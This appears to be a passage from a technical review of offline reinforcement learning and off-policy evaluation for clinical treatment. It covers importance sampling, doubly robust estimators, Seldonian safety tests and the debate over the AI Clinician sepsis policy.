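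The difficulty comes from records of states that no policy can reach. States rarely repeat in the data, so the learner cannot tell which ones are reachable, and the unreachable ones distort its estimate of what the actions do. Real records are collected by following policies, which rules out the extreme form of this problem. For such records, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound on the number needed. It is the smallest of three terms, one polynomial in S, one exponential in C and one exponential in the effective horizon. The bound is therefore small at moderate values, and for an effective horizon of 10 it never exceeds about 1,000 records.

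### Why pessimism does not help

Pessimistic value iteration lowers its estimates where the records are thin, and one might hope that this also guards against wrong features. In the dose example, a cautious learner could approve a dose only if the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for its harm is below 0.5. With the same scatter of 0.2 in individual measurements and an average draw of patients, the rule gives:

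| Patients in the records | Highest dose approved | True harm at that dose |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6.7 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 14.3 | 2.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.9 | 2.23 |

The rule is safe with 15 patients only because the interval is so wide. Adding patients makes the cautious learner more dangerous, because the interval narrows around the wrong line.

The penalty in pessimistic value iteration has the same weakness. Its formula uses the features of the recorded patients and doses but none of their outcomes, so the penalty does not grow when the fit is poor. The algorithm's guarantee also assumes an exact linear MDP, so it does not cover even small errors in the features.

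Other pessimistic methods keep every candidate function that fits the records well enough and judge a policy by the lowest value any of them assigns it. Jiang and Xie's proof that this value is a lower limit requires the policy's real value function to be among the candidates. In the dose example, all the candidates are straight lines. Those that fit the records have slopes near 0.033, and even the most pessimistic of them does not follow the curve.

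The learner could add a margin for misspecification. If the true harm is within ζ of some line through the origin, the fitted slope is off by at most ζ/3 for these five doses, so with unlimited data the true harm at dose x is at most 0.033x + ζx/3 + ζ. Setting ζ to 0.027, the error visible in the records, allows doses up to 11.2, where the true harm is 1.26. Setting it to 0.39, the error over the whole range up to 15, allows only doses up to 0.7, which rules out most of the doses doctors already give. The records can't supply a better bound, but a pharmacologist who knew from another source that the line is off by at most 0.084 between doses 0 and 7 could approve doses up to 6.8, which is both safe and useful.

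### When both conditions fail

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of General Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, sort the positive results in this field by their assumptions. Some assume only realisability but need data even more exploratory than a bounded C for every policy would require. Others accept data that cover a single policy but require some form of completeness. They found no result with weak assumptions about both the function class and the data. The 2026 work of Liu and colleagues, described in the previous section, adds a condition on how the learner chooses between actions.

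The lower bounds show what can happen in the worst process, not how strongly a particular ward would magnify an error. The error can also go in either direction. If the true harm were 0.15√x, the learner would be too cautious, because the line fitted at doses 0 to 4 would reach 0.5 at dose 5.9, although doses up to 11.1 would be safe. With enough patients, records at doses 0 to 4 can show which way the curve bends over that range, but not whether it keeps bending that way up to dose 15.

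## Can a policy's value be estimated before anyone uses it?

The last check on a learned policy is usually off-policy evaluation, in which an analyst estimates the policy's value from the records of patients whom doctors treated using their own judgment. Sun and Tang evaluated their sepsis policies this way. The analyst normally uses patients who were left out of training. This guards against luck in the training data but not against gaps in coverage, because the same doctors treated those patients and avoided the same doses.

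### Reweighting the patients

Suppose doctors gave each of 100 patients with low blood pressure a large dose with probability 0.2, and 16 of the 20 who received it recovered. A hospital wants to know what fraction would recover if everyone got the large dose. *Importance sampling* counts each of the 20 five times, because each had a one-in-five chance of receiving the large dose. The estimated recovery rate is 5 × 16 / 100 = 0.8.

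With several decisions, the ratios multiply. If π is the target policy, π_b the behaviour policy and R a patient's total reward, each patient has the weight

w = the product over all decisions of π(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

and the estimated value is (1/N) Σ wR over the N patients. This formula contains no feature map, so it needs neither realisability nor Bellman completeness. It does need coverage, since doctors must sometimes have given every dose that the policy would choose. The records must also include whatever influenced both the dose and the outcome, a condition that a later section takes up.

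The analyst must also know π_b. A website that picks advertisements by computer can log the probability of each choice, but Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, point out that nobody knows these probabilities for human clinicians. The analyst therefore has to estimate them, and the errors multiply across decisions. If each estimated probability is 5 per cent too low, the weight after 18 decisions is 2.5 times too large.

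Importance sampling is correct on average but can be far off in any one sample. If 30 of the 100 patients happened to receive the large dose and 24 recovered, the estimated recovery rate would be 1.2. *Weighted importance sampling* avoids such impossible values by dividing by the sum of the weights:

Σ wR / Σ w

This gives 24/30 = 0.8. The weighted form is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the data grow.

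In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tried both forms on a sepsis policy whose true value had to lie between −100 and 100. The unweighted estimates fell outside that range by many orders of magnitude. The researchers weighted each reward only by the decisions before it, but this doesn't help when the only reward is for survival at the end.

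### How many patients match

Most learned policies are fixed rules that assign one dose to each state. A patient who received any other dose, even once, has a weight of zero. If the policy and the doctors agree on 80 per cent of decisions, and agreement at one decision is independent of agreement at the next, they agree on all 18 decisions for 0.8¹⁸ = 1.8 per cent of patients. In a cohort of 3,855, the size of Gottesman and colleagues' test set, that is about 69 people. The table gives the number of matching patients for other cases under the same assumption.

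| Agreement per decision | 4 decisions | 13 decisions | 18 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 926 | 37 | 6 |
| 80% | 1,579 | 212 | 69 |
| 90% | 2,529 | 980 | 579 |
| 95% | 3,140 | 1,979 | 1,531 |

The usual formula for the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw². It equals the number of matching patients if they all have the same weight, and is smaller otherwise. Gottesman and colleagues instead counted the patients with non-zero weight and found an average of 25 out of 3,855. A year later, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2019) described this as "only a few dozen". Even a rule that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

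The matching patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for the whole cohort. If each decision has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing with the policy, a patient with four decisions is 23 times as likely to match as one with 18. Giving the few long stays larger weights corrects for this in principle, but the estimate for long stays then depends on a handful of patients.

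A policy close to current practice is much easier to evaluate. If it changes one decision per stay and leaves the rest to the doctors, the weight has a single factor. If the policy and the doctors agree on that decision for 80 per cent of patients, about 3,084 patients match. For this reason, Gottesman and colleagues expect learning from records to be most reliable for refining existing treatments and less reliable for discovering new ones.

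### How deaths vanish from the estimate

A dangerous policy can get an excellent score. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and 200 are severely ill. Doctors treat half of the mildly ill, and 2 per cent die in both the treated and untreated groups. Doctors treat all of the severely ill, and half die. Without treatment, all 200 would die.

A policy of never treating anyone has a true death rate of 21.6 per cent, compared with 11.6 per cent under the doctors, but weighted importance sampling estimates its death rate at 2 per cent. The doctors treated all 200 severely ill patients, so those patients have a weight of zero and their 100 deaths are not counted. The estimate uses only the 400 untreated mild cases, of whom eight died.

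Nanayakkara and colleagues describe this danger for sepsis policies that withhold treatment from critical patients. Gottesman and colleagues encountered it in one of their comparisons, where the policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to perform better than both the learned policy and the doctors.

Unweighted importance sampling can also hide the deaths, depending on how the analyst defines the reward. If the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, missing patients count as deaths, and the estimated death rate is 21.6 per cent. If the reward is 0 for survival and −1 for death, they count as survivors, and the estimate is 1.6 per cent. The weights should average about 1, but here they average 0.8, which means that a fifth of the policy's patients have no counterpart in the records. After 18 decisions, though, the average weight is often too noisy to reveal such a gap.

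Coverage doesn't help much when doctors rarely choose the action being evaluated. If they left 1 per cent of severe cases untreated, we would expect two untreated patients among 200 severe cases, each with an importance weight of 100, but there would be a 13 per cent chance that the records contained none.

### Estimating the value with a model

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids the product of ratios. It runs the backward regressions from earlier sections but follows the target policy, where LSVI-UCB takes the best next action. At decision h it chooses the function Q_h that minimises

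Σ [r + Q_{h+1}(s′, π(s′)) − Q_h(s, a)]²

over the recorded patients, with Q_{H+1} = 0. The estimated value is the average of Q_1(s, π(s)) over the patients' first states.

This method uses data from every patient, including those who never received the policy's doses, and the analyst doesn't need to know how likely the doctors were to choose each dose. The usual guarantee instead requires realisability and Bellman completeness for the policy, and data that cover it. When completeness fails, the exponential lower bound of Wang and colleagues applies to estimating a policy's value.

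An analyst who evaluates a policy with the same features used to produce it may also repeat the original mistake. In the previous section's example, a straight line fitted to doses 0 to 4 predicted a harm of 0.5 at dose 15, when the true harm was 2.25. Fitted Q-evaluation with the same feature would again give 0.5. With importance sampling, the analyst would at least see that no patient's treatment matched the policy.

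*Doubly robust* estimators combine the two methods. Nan Jiang and Lihong Li developed one for sequences of decisions in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015). It starts from a model's prediction Q̂ and uses importance weights to correct the prediction errors. Working backwards through each patient's record, it computes

V_h = Q̂(s, π(s)) + [π(a | s) / π_b(a | s)] × [r + V_{h+1} − Q̂(s, a)]

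and averages V_1 over the patients. In the example where 30 of 100 patients received the large dose and 24 recovered, suppose the model predicts a recovery rate of 0.7 for that dose. The estimate is 0.7 + 5 × (24 − 30 × 0.7) / 100 = 0.85, much closer to the true 0.8 than the 1.2 from importance sampling.

With enough data, the estimate is right if either the doctors' probabilities or the model is right, which is why the method is called doubly robust. But in both cases the data must include the doses the policy would choose, unless the model happens to be right about doses that nobody gave. When a patient receives a dose the fixed policy would not have chosen, the ratio is zero and the model's prediction replaces the rest of the record. If the doctors' doses match the policy's 80 per cent of the time, this happens on average after fewer than four of the 18 decisions.

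*Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) extended the method and reported errors often orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier estimators. A weighted doubly robust estimator did less well in the sepsis study. The doctors' policy in that study had a value of about 30, and eliminating all deaths without shortening stays would have raised it to about 50. The model alone gave an estimate of 70 for the learned policy. Some of this overestimate carried over into the doubly robust estimate, which was higher for the learned policy than for the doctors'. The apparent advantage disappeared when Gottesman and colleagues used weighted importance sampling without the model.

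### A lower bound on the value

A cautious hospital would want a figure that the policy's value almost certainly exceeds. Standard inequalities can supply one, but they depend on the largest weight that could occur. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) illustrates the problem with a simulated car that has to climb a hill in at most 20 decisions. Returns were scaled to lie between 0 and 1 before weighting, and the average of 100,000 weighted returns was 0.191. The largest weighted return was 316, but values in the billions were possible. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard choice, therefore gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million.

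Their solution was to cap every weighted return at some number c. Capping can only reduce the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true value. If Y = min(wR, c), V is the sample variance of Y and n is the number of records, then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy's value is at least

average of Y − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

They chose c using a twentieth of the records and computed the bound on the rest, so that the choice of c would not invalidate the bound. For the car, the bound was 0.154.

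This theorem requires independent records, known behaviour probabilities and rewards with known limits, but it does not assume a linear MDP. Gaps in coverage make the bound looser but not false. This is because Thomas and colleagues rescale all returns to lie between 0 and 1, so a missing patient counts as a return of 0, the worst outcome.

A useful lower bound requires a lot of data. Suppose 62 of the 69 matching patients survived, and the doctors had an 80 per cent chance of choosing the policy's dose at every decision. Each matching patient then has a weight of 55.5, so the estimated survival rate is 89 per cent. With c = 55.5 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is 46 per cent. This is below the cohort's actual survival rate of 79 per cent, so the policy could not pass. Bringing the bound to within five percentage points of the estimate would take about 160,000 patients.

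Advertisers can collect as much data as the bound needs. Thomas and colleagues tested it in a simulator built from the records of a company website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. They needed two million visitor histories to show with 95 per cent confidence that a new policy earned more clicks than the old one. According to *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020), a tight bound can take ten million histories.

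Tighter bounds require further assumptions. One is a limit on how fast the Q-function can change between similar states and doses. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) assumes realisability, meaning that the chosen function class contains the policy's Q-function. Another option is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the records to see how much the estimate varies. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) cites a tenfold reduction in the data needed, but the bootstrap's stated confidence level is only approximate.

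### Algorithms that can decline to answer

A lower bound can also become part of the learning algorithm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character of Isaac Asimov's, if it satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns, and g measures a behaviour the user wants to avoid, with positive values counting as a violation. A typical Seldonian algorithm splits the data in two, using the first part to choose a candidate policy and the second to compute a confidence bound on g. If the bound is above zero, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place.

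The main reinforcement learning test was a simulation of a person with type 1 diabetes who injects insulin before meals. Two settings determine the dose, one for the current blood sugar and one for the size of the meal. The algorithm could change how these settings were chosen only if the data gave enough confidence that low blood sugar would not become worse. It never made low blood sugar worse in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A comparison algorithm that merely penalised low blood sugar in its reward often made it worse.

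The experiment needed so little data because the simulated patient used settings drawn at random each day from a known distribution. Each day therefore had a single weight, however many meals it contained. Hospital records rarely have this structure, since doctors don't pick a complete treatment rule at random for each patient.

When Thomas and colleagues required that the time with high blood sugar not increase, the algorithm also correctly returned no solution in every trial. All 27 available changes would have either increased that time or lowered the overall reward. The guarantee covers only the harms that the user specifies, so without this constraint the algorithm's policies often increased high blood sugar.

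Even for those harms, the diabetes guarantee is approximate, because its t-test assumes that the average of the weighted results is normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms "quasi-Seldonian" and say that theirs is not meant for direct clinical use. The confidence level also applies only to a single run. A team that submits 20 harmful policies to independent tests with δ = 0.05 could have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The diabetes algorithm allows for this by dividing δ among its candidates.

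The basic guarantee also assumes that future patients resemble those in the records. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a policy may stop working in the same hospital within a year if treatment standards shift. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) cites a 2020 extension for processes that change over time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the safety test to language models. A Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but can't make somebody else's finished model safer. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) does this by rejecting some of the model's outputs, but it controls the average risk and gives no high-probability bound.

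### A single bad record

All these bounds assume that the records are accurate. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Ozisik and Thomas asked how far an attacker could raise the lower bound by adding k false records. The most effective false record combines the largest possible weight with the best possible outcome. They found that one such record can be enough to badly violate the safety guarantee.

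One added record can dominate a weighted importance sampling estimate. Suppose all 69 patients whose treatment matched the policy's had died, and someone adds the record of a survivor who received the policy's dose at all 18 decisions. If the doctors had only a 50 per cent chance of choosing that dose each time, this record has a weight of 2¹⁸ = 262,144, while the 69 real patients together have about 3,800. The estimated survival rate rises from zero to 98.6 per cent. A safety test that uses Hoeffding's inequality subtracts only about two percentage points from that.

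Weighted importance sampling never had a strict guarantee, because dividing by the sum of the weights makes the patients' contributions depend on one another. Developers often prefer it anyway because it needs less data. Data can also be corrupted without an attacker. Ozisik and Thomas mention hand-written intensive care notes, which may contain the wrong drug or the wrong patient's name.

They propose capping the weights at a level that depends on how many false records the test should withstand. Their formula requires a cap of about 19 to keep ten false records among the 3,855 patients from raising the unweighted bound by more than five percentage points. That cap would also reduce the real patients' weights from 55.5 to 19, lowering the estimate for the policy with 62 survivors from 89 to 31 per cent. The test would therefore reject that policy however good it was. In its meta-review,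 NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, suggested telling lay readers that a mathematical guarantee does not replace medical oversight.

### What a released data set must preserve

Hospitals and companies often simplify their records before sharing them. In *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) show when this makes a policy's value impossible to determine. For a single decision, all patient histories merged into one record must have the same weight π(a | s) / π_b(a | s) for each action, where π is the policy being evaluated and π_b is the policy that produced the data. If the weights differ, even unlimited data may not determine the policy's value.

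Suppose an app sends walking suggestions to a random half of its users, and a new policy would send them only to people who have been sitting. Half the users were sitting, but the released data doesn't record which ones. It shows that half the people who got a suggestion walked, as did half of those who didn't get one. It may be that sitting people walk only if they get a suggestion and everyone else walks only if they don't. Everyone would then walk under the new policy. If the effects are reversed, nobody would. Both cases produce the same released data, so that data alone can't determine the new policy's value.

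Lee and colleagues looked for this problem in HeartSteps, a study of such suggestions that recorded steps minute by minute. A later version of the study used a threshold of 150 steps in the preceding 40 minutes. With the minutes grouped into five-minute bins, about 6.6 per cent of 6,590 decision points could have fallen on either side of the threshold. With 30-minute bins, the figure was between 33 and 51 per cent, depending on where the bins started. Adding back just the 40-minute total resolved every case.

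A release can therefore drop much of its detail if it keeps the distinctions that the evaluation needs. In video-recommendation data, Lee and colleagues split each coarse record into at most 64 groups. Grouping users by how the policies would treat them narrowed the range of possible differences between policies by a median of 93 per cent, while grouping them by their own features or at random narrowed it by only 26 to 30 per cent. But the publisher has to know in advance which policies people will want to evaluate, and a hospital that releases its records today can't know which policies someone will learn from them later.

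## What went wrong with treatment policies learned for sepsis?

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, but nobody knows the best amounts or timing. MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston teaching hospital, made sepsis the usual test case for learning treatment from records. None of the studies in this section used a learned policy to treat patients. The harms they describe are inferred from simulations or from comparing a policy's advice with what doctors did.

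### How the AI Clinician learned

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described the best-known system in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained it on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals. Each record covered up to 72 hours in four-hour steps, with 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory results.

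A clustering program sorted the four-hour records into 750 groups by similarity, and each group became a state. Two more states stood for death and discharge. The researchers divided fluids into five levels (none, and four quartiles of the doses doctors gave) and did the same for vasopressors, which made 25 possible actions. They then counted how often each action in each state led to each of the other states and turned the counts into transition probabilities. To keep the policy close to familiar treatments, they dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times.

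The reward was 100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. The learning method was *policy iteration*, which starts with a random policy, calculates its value in every state, switches to the action with the highest value in each state, and repeats until the policy stops changing. For a finite table of probabilities, this finds the exact best policy for that table.

The team repeated the procedure 500 times with different random selections of patients and different clusters. They scored each policy by weighted importance sampling on the patients left out of training, and kept the one with the highest 95 per cent lower bound. On the other hospitals' records, the median estimated value was 84.5 for this policy and 56.9 for the doctors. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Under it, patients would have received vasopressors 30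 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent in the records. Deaths were least common among patients whose doses happened to match the recommendations. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the value of the policy's treatment was "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians.

The estimate is implausibly good. Rewards lost 1 per cent of their value per step, so if stays lasted about 14 steps, as in MIMIC-III, a policy that saved everyone would score about 87. The doctors' score of 56.9 would then correspond to a death rate of about 17 per cent, close to the 16.4 per cent that the hospitals recorded, and the policy's score of 84.5 to a death rate of about 1.4 per cent. Changing fluids and vasopressors would have had to prevent more than nine in ten deaths. The same paper notes that a decade or more of attempts at new treatments had failed to reduce mortality from sepsis.

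Part of the problem was that the estimate depended on few patients. Komorowski and colleagues avoided the zero weights that a fixed policy produces by evaluating a softened one, which gives the recommended dose 99 per cent of the time and some other dose 1 per cent of the time. But if the 24 other doses share that 1 per cent equally, and doctors chose each dose equally often, a single mismatch makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would. Patients who matched at nearly every step still decide the result, so the effective sample size is still small, though the nonzero weights make this harder to see.

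The doctors' probabilities were also uncertain. When the team re-estimated them with 500 different clusterings, the policy's lower bound was above the doctors' upper bound in 66.4 per cent of cases.

### The dispute over giving no drugs

The paper also plotted the estimated value of a policy that never gives fluids or vasopressors. In most of the 500 models, this policy scored higher than the doctors' treatment. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, took this as a sign that either the model or the evaluation was wrong, because withholding these drugs from septic patients should not be better on average than treating them.

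They blamed the evaluation, which counts the deaths of very sick patients against the doctors but, as in the previous section's example, gives them almost no weight when scoring a policy that would have treated those patients differently.

Jeter and colleagues then tried to rebuild the system using data from 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. About 40 per cent of them died. The best learned policy had an estimated value of 40, which corresponds to a death rate of about 30 per cent. Yet the policy advised no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for much of a fifteen-hour period.

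Their diagnosis goes too far in saying that the weighting favoured easy cases during training, because policy iteration uses no importance weights. The team first used the weights when picking one policy out of 500, so the weights could only have favoured policies that already looked good on easy cases.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that the no-drug estimate was meaningless. Weighted importance sampling evaluates the no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest. They argued that the learned policy did not have this problem, because it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. They reasoned that a strong bias towards healthy, untreated patients would have made the policy recommend no drugs most of the time.

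This shows that the learned policy differs from the no-drug policy, but not that the learned policy's score is reliable. The bias depends on which patients are weighted most heavily, and a policy can recommend high doses on average while its score comes mainly from stable patients whose treatment was easy to match. Checking whether the heavily weighted patients were less ill than the rest of the cohort would have addressed the question more directly. A practical problem also remains, because an analyst can discard the no-drug policy's high score knowing in advance that the policy is bad, but has no such knowledge about a new policy.

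Komorowski and colleagues had stronger answers on other points. The rebuilt system used a different model, hourly steps and under a third as many patients, so its behaviour is weak evidence about the original. They called the patient with low blood pressure a "cherry-picked" example, and asked why that patient's own doctors had tolerated such low pressure for more than ten hours with little increase in the drug. They also defended rewarding survival alone, rather than including blood pressure in the reward as Jeter and colleagues wanted. Earlier trials had found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets, and improving short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival.

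Both sides agreed that the system needed prospective tests before anyone used it on patients. Komorowski and colleagues described it as a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly.

### How rare were the recommended doses?

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues sought to show that the policy avoided treatments doctors almost never used. They counted the states in which more than 5 per cent of the doctors' decisions matched the recommended action and found 513 out of 750, which they summarised as "over 2/3 of the time".

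In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, doctors took the recommended action 5 per cent of the time or less. Choosing at random among the 25 actions would select it 4 per cent of the time. A policy that always takes the recommended action in one of these states takes it at least 20 times as often as the doctors did. If the policy's patients reach that state as often as the recorded patients did, the concentrability coefficient C is at least 20. A patient whose treatment matched the policy in three such states would have a weight of at least 8,000 from those three decisions alone.

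The count weights every state equally, no matter how many patients pass through it. "Over 2/3 of the time" therefore means over 2/3 of states, and the share of decisions for actual patients could be higher or lower.

By a rough calculation, a recommendation could rest on only 13 records. The training set had 13,666 patients with an average of 14.4 steps each, or about 197,000 decisions. That is about 263 per state, so a treatment chosen in 5 per cent of them would have 13 records, from which the program had to estimate the probabilities of moving to any of 752 states. Komorowski and colleagues' cutoff of five removed the thinnest data, including cases like the earlier example of a treatment that two lucky patients had received. But a cutoff is a weaker safeguard than the penalty in pessimistic value iteration, because policy iteration picks the action with the highest estimate even if that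 action barely passed the cutoff and the alternatives have hundreds of records.

### Were 750 states enough?

A transition table satisfies the linear-MDP condition only if the state contains everything needed to predict the next state. Two patients in the same cluster must therefore face the same risks under the same treatment. Jeter and colleagues asked for evidence that the transition table fitted the data.

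Komorowski and colleagues responded with a simulation of 2.5 million virtual patients. The table predicted a death rate of 22.47 per cent, and the real rate was 22.5 per cent. The average stay was 14.51 steps in the simulation and 14.42 in the records. But the virtual patients received doses according to the doctors' policy, so the simulation tested the table mainly where the records contained plenty of data. It could not show whether the table's predictions are accurate when a different policy repeatedly takes the rarer actions.

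Gottesman and colleagues tested how clustering affected the learned policy, keeping the patients and the learning algorithm the same throughout. They sorted MIMIC-III patients' measurements into 100 clusters, learned a sepsis policy, and then repeated the process four times, each with a different random start for the clustering program. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14 per cent.

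A doctor who asked for the best dose would usually have received a different answer after a medically meaningless change. This suggests a failure in the features, perhaps combined with too little data to tell the doses apart. The disagreement does not prove that any of these policies is harmful, since several doses may be almost equally good for the same patient.

Limiting the actions available to a policy can also distort it. Gottesman and colleagues trained a program that could decide only whether to put a patient on a breathing tube. It recommended the tube noticeably more often than doctors did, because it had learned to recognize patients who needed more care and the tube was the only care it could recommend. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the overuse disappeared.

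### Why learned policies withheld treatment from the sickest

When Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to the sepsis records, the policies it learned tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high organ failure scores. Doctors treat these patients most aggressively.

Doctors give high doses to nearly all very sick sepsis patients, and many still die from the illness. The records therefore link high doses with death. Because they contain almost no equally sick patients who went untreated, the algorithm may rate no treatment as the better option.

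Wrong features can produce this outcome even without bad luck. Suppose mildly ill patients survive 99 per cent of the time without treatment and 97 per cent of the time with it, because doctors treat those who look slightly worse. Severely ill patients are all treated, and 50 per cent survive. A regression with one term for severity and one for treatment fits all three groups exactly. It attributes a drop in survival of 47 percentage points to severe illness and 2 to treatment, so it predicts that 52 per cent of severely ill patients would survive without treatment. The learned policy therefore withholds treatment from them. If they would all in fact die without it, every severely ill patient whom doctors would have saved would die under the policy. No record contradicts the prediction, because the data include no untreated severely ill patients.

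Three conditions fail in this example. The data include no untreated patients with severe illness, so C is infinite for the learned policy. The features cannot express that treatment matters more in severe illness, which breaks realisability. The records also omit whatever made doctors treat some mildly ill patients and not others.

A learner that uses a table does not extrapolate from mild cases, but it still needs a starting value for treatments that were never tried in a given state. If that value is 0, and survival earns 100 and death −100, the learner ranks an untried treatment above any treatment under which more than half the patients die. Pessimism would prevent this by starting untried treatments at the lowest possible value.

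The published AI Clinician used a cutoff to avoid cells with no data, and it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. Gottesman and colleagues' finding therefore concerns other policies trained on the same kind of data. It is evidence that the method has a dangerous tendency, but nobody observed that tendency in treated patients.

When patients are dying, doctors often stop vasopressors because they and the family have chosen comfort care, but the records rarely mark this change of purpose. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) cites studies in which the share of deceased intensive-care patients who had life support withdrawn ranged from 0 to 84 per cent. A program that imitates doctors can learn to withdraw vasopressors from patients whom doctors would still be trying to save. Its average error against the recorded doses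 would not reveal this, because copying the records keeps that error low.

Komorowski and colleagues knew of this problem and tried to exclude such patients by removing people who had received vasopressors, had stopped receiving them by the end of the data collection and died within the next 24 hours. This rule removes some deaths that followed the end of treatment but keeps the survivors whose treatment also ended, so it may make stopping vasopressors look safer than it is. More generally, these models assume that the records contain every influence on both treatment and outcome, which *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of the field, calls "rarely true".

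### When a random policy wins

Each sepsis study chose its own reward and method of estimating a policy's value. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested how much these choices matter in *Position*. They compared ten policies on nine measures, in 13 groups of patients, with three rewards and five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. Four of the policies came from reinforcement learning algorithms and one from a neural network that imitated doctors. The other five were crude rules, such as giving random doses, no drugs, or the maximum dose of both drugs.

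The table shows some of their results for a reward based on an early-warning score. Each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1 depending on how ill the patient appears, so values closer to zero are better. The last column is an F1 score, which measures agreement with the doctors' doses on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | The same, with bootstrapping | Doubly robust | Agreement with doctors |
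|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −4.40 | −0.35 | 0.19 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −5.76 | −1.55 | 0.19 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −4.81 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −3.88 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −4.48 | −0.71 | 0.32 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −5.31 | −0.51 | 0.33 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −5.41 | −1.54 | 0.22 |

The doctors' actual score was −4.39. Under weighted importance sampling, random doses scored higher than the doctors and three of the four learning algorithms. Under the doubly robust estimator, every policy in the table scored higher than the doctors, including the one that gives no drugs and the one that gives the maximum dose. A score of −0.14 would mean that septic patients looked almost healthy throughout their stay. No treatment could achieve that, because they are already ill at the first reading.

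The ranking of the algorithms also changed. The deep Q-network, which has no safeguard against untried actions, scored best among the algorithms on all three estimates but rarely matched the doctors' choices. Implicit Q-learning matched them most often and came last by weighted importance sampling. Luo and colleagues counted how often each policy came first. The deep Q-network came first most often with the early-warning reward, and conservative Q-learning did with a reward for survival alone. With a reward based on organ failure, a policy that imitated the doctors came first more often than any of the reinforcement learning algorithms.

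Luo and colleagues traced part of the problem to the estimates of how likely doctors were to choose each dose. These estimates were worst where the probabilities were small, which is also where the weights are largest. Adjusting the probabilities with a standard calibration method made the largest weights larger still. The doubly robust estimator's guarantee requires at least one of these probabilities or its model of future rewards to be right, but both were wrong. The reward model was often furthest off where it predicted the best outcomes.

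The study used a single data set, and some of its results were positive. Among patients whose condition improved quickly but fluctuated a lot, conservative Q-learning did better than imitation on nearly every measure and agreed with the doctors slightly more often. This could be a real advantage for that group, but Luo and colleagues examined twelve groups, so at least one favourable result might be due to chance.

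Researchers still evaluate policies in much the same way. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses a language model to propose treatments, but it keeps the grid of 25 actions and estimates the policies' values from past records. Its main test set contains 500 stays from MIMIC-III, and a separate analysis covers 571 patients from a hospital in Beijing.

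### Inventing outcomes for untried treatments

Researchers can avoid off-policy evaluation by building a simulator from the records and running every policy in it. ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark released in 2024, does this with the AI Clinician's method. The current version has 713 states for living patients and 25 actions, and a policy's value is the probability that a patient treated under it survives. Because the transition probabilities are fixed, anyone can calculate that value exactly.

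The simulator needs an outcome for every action in every state, including actions doctors almost never took. It estimates an outcome from the records only if they contain that action more than 20 times in that state. Of the 17,825 combinations of state and action, 2,238 meet this threshold, or about three actions per state, so the designers had to invent outcomes for the other 87 per cent.

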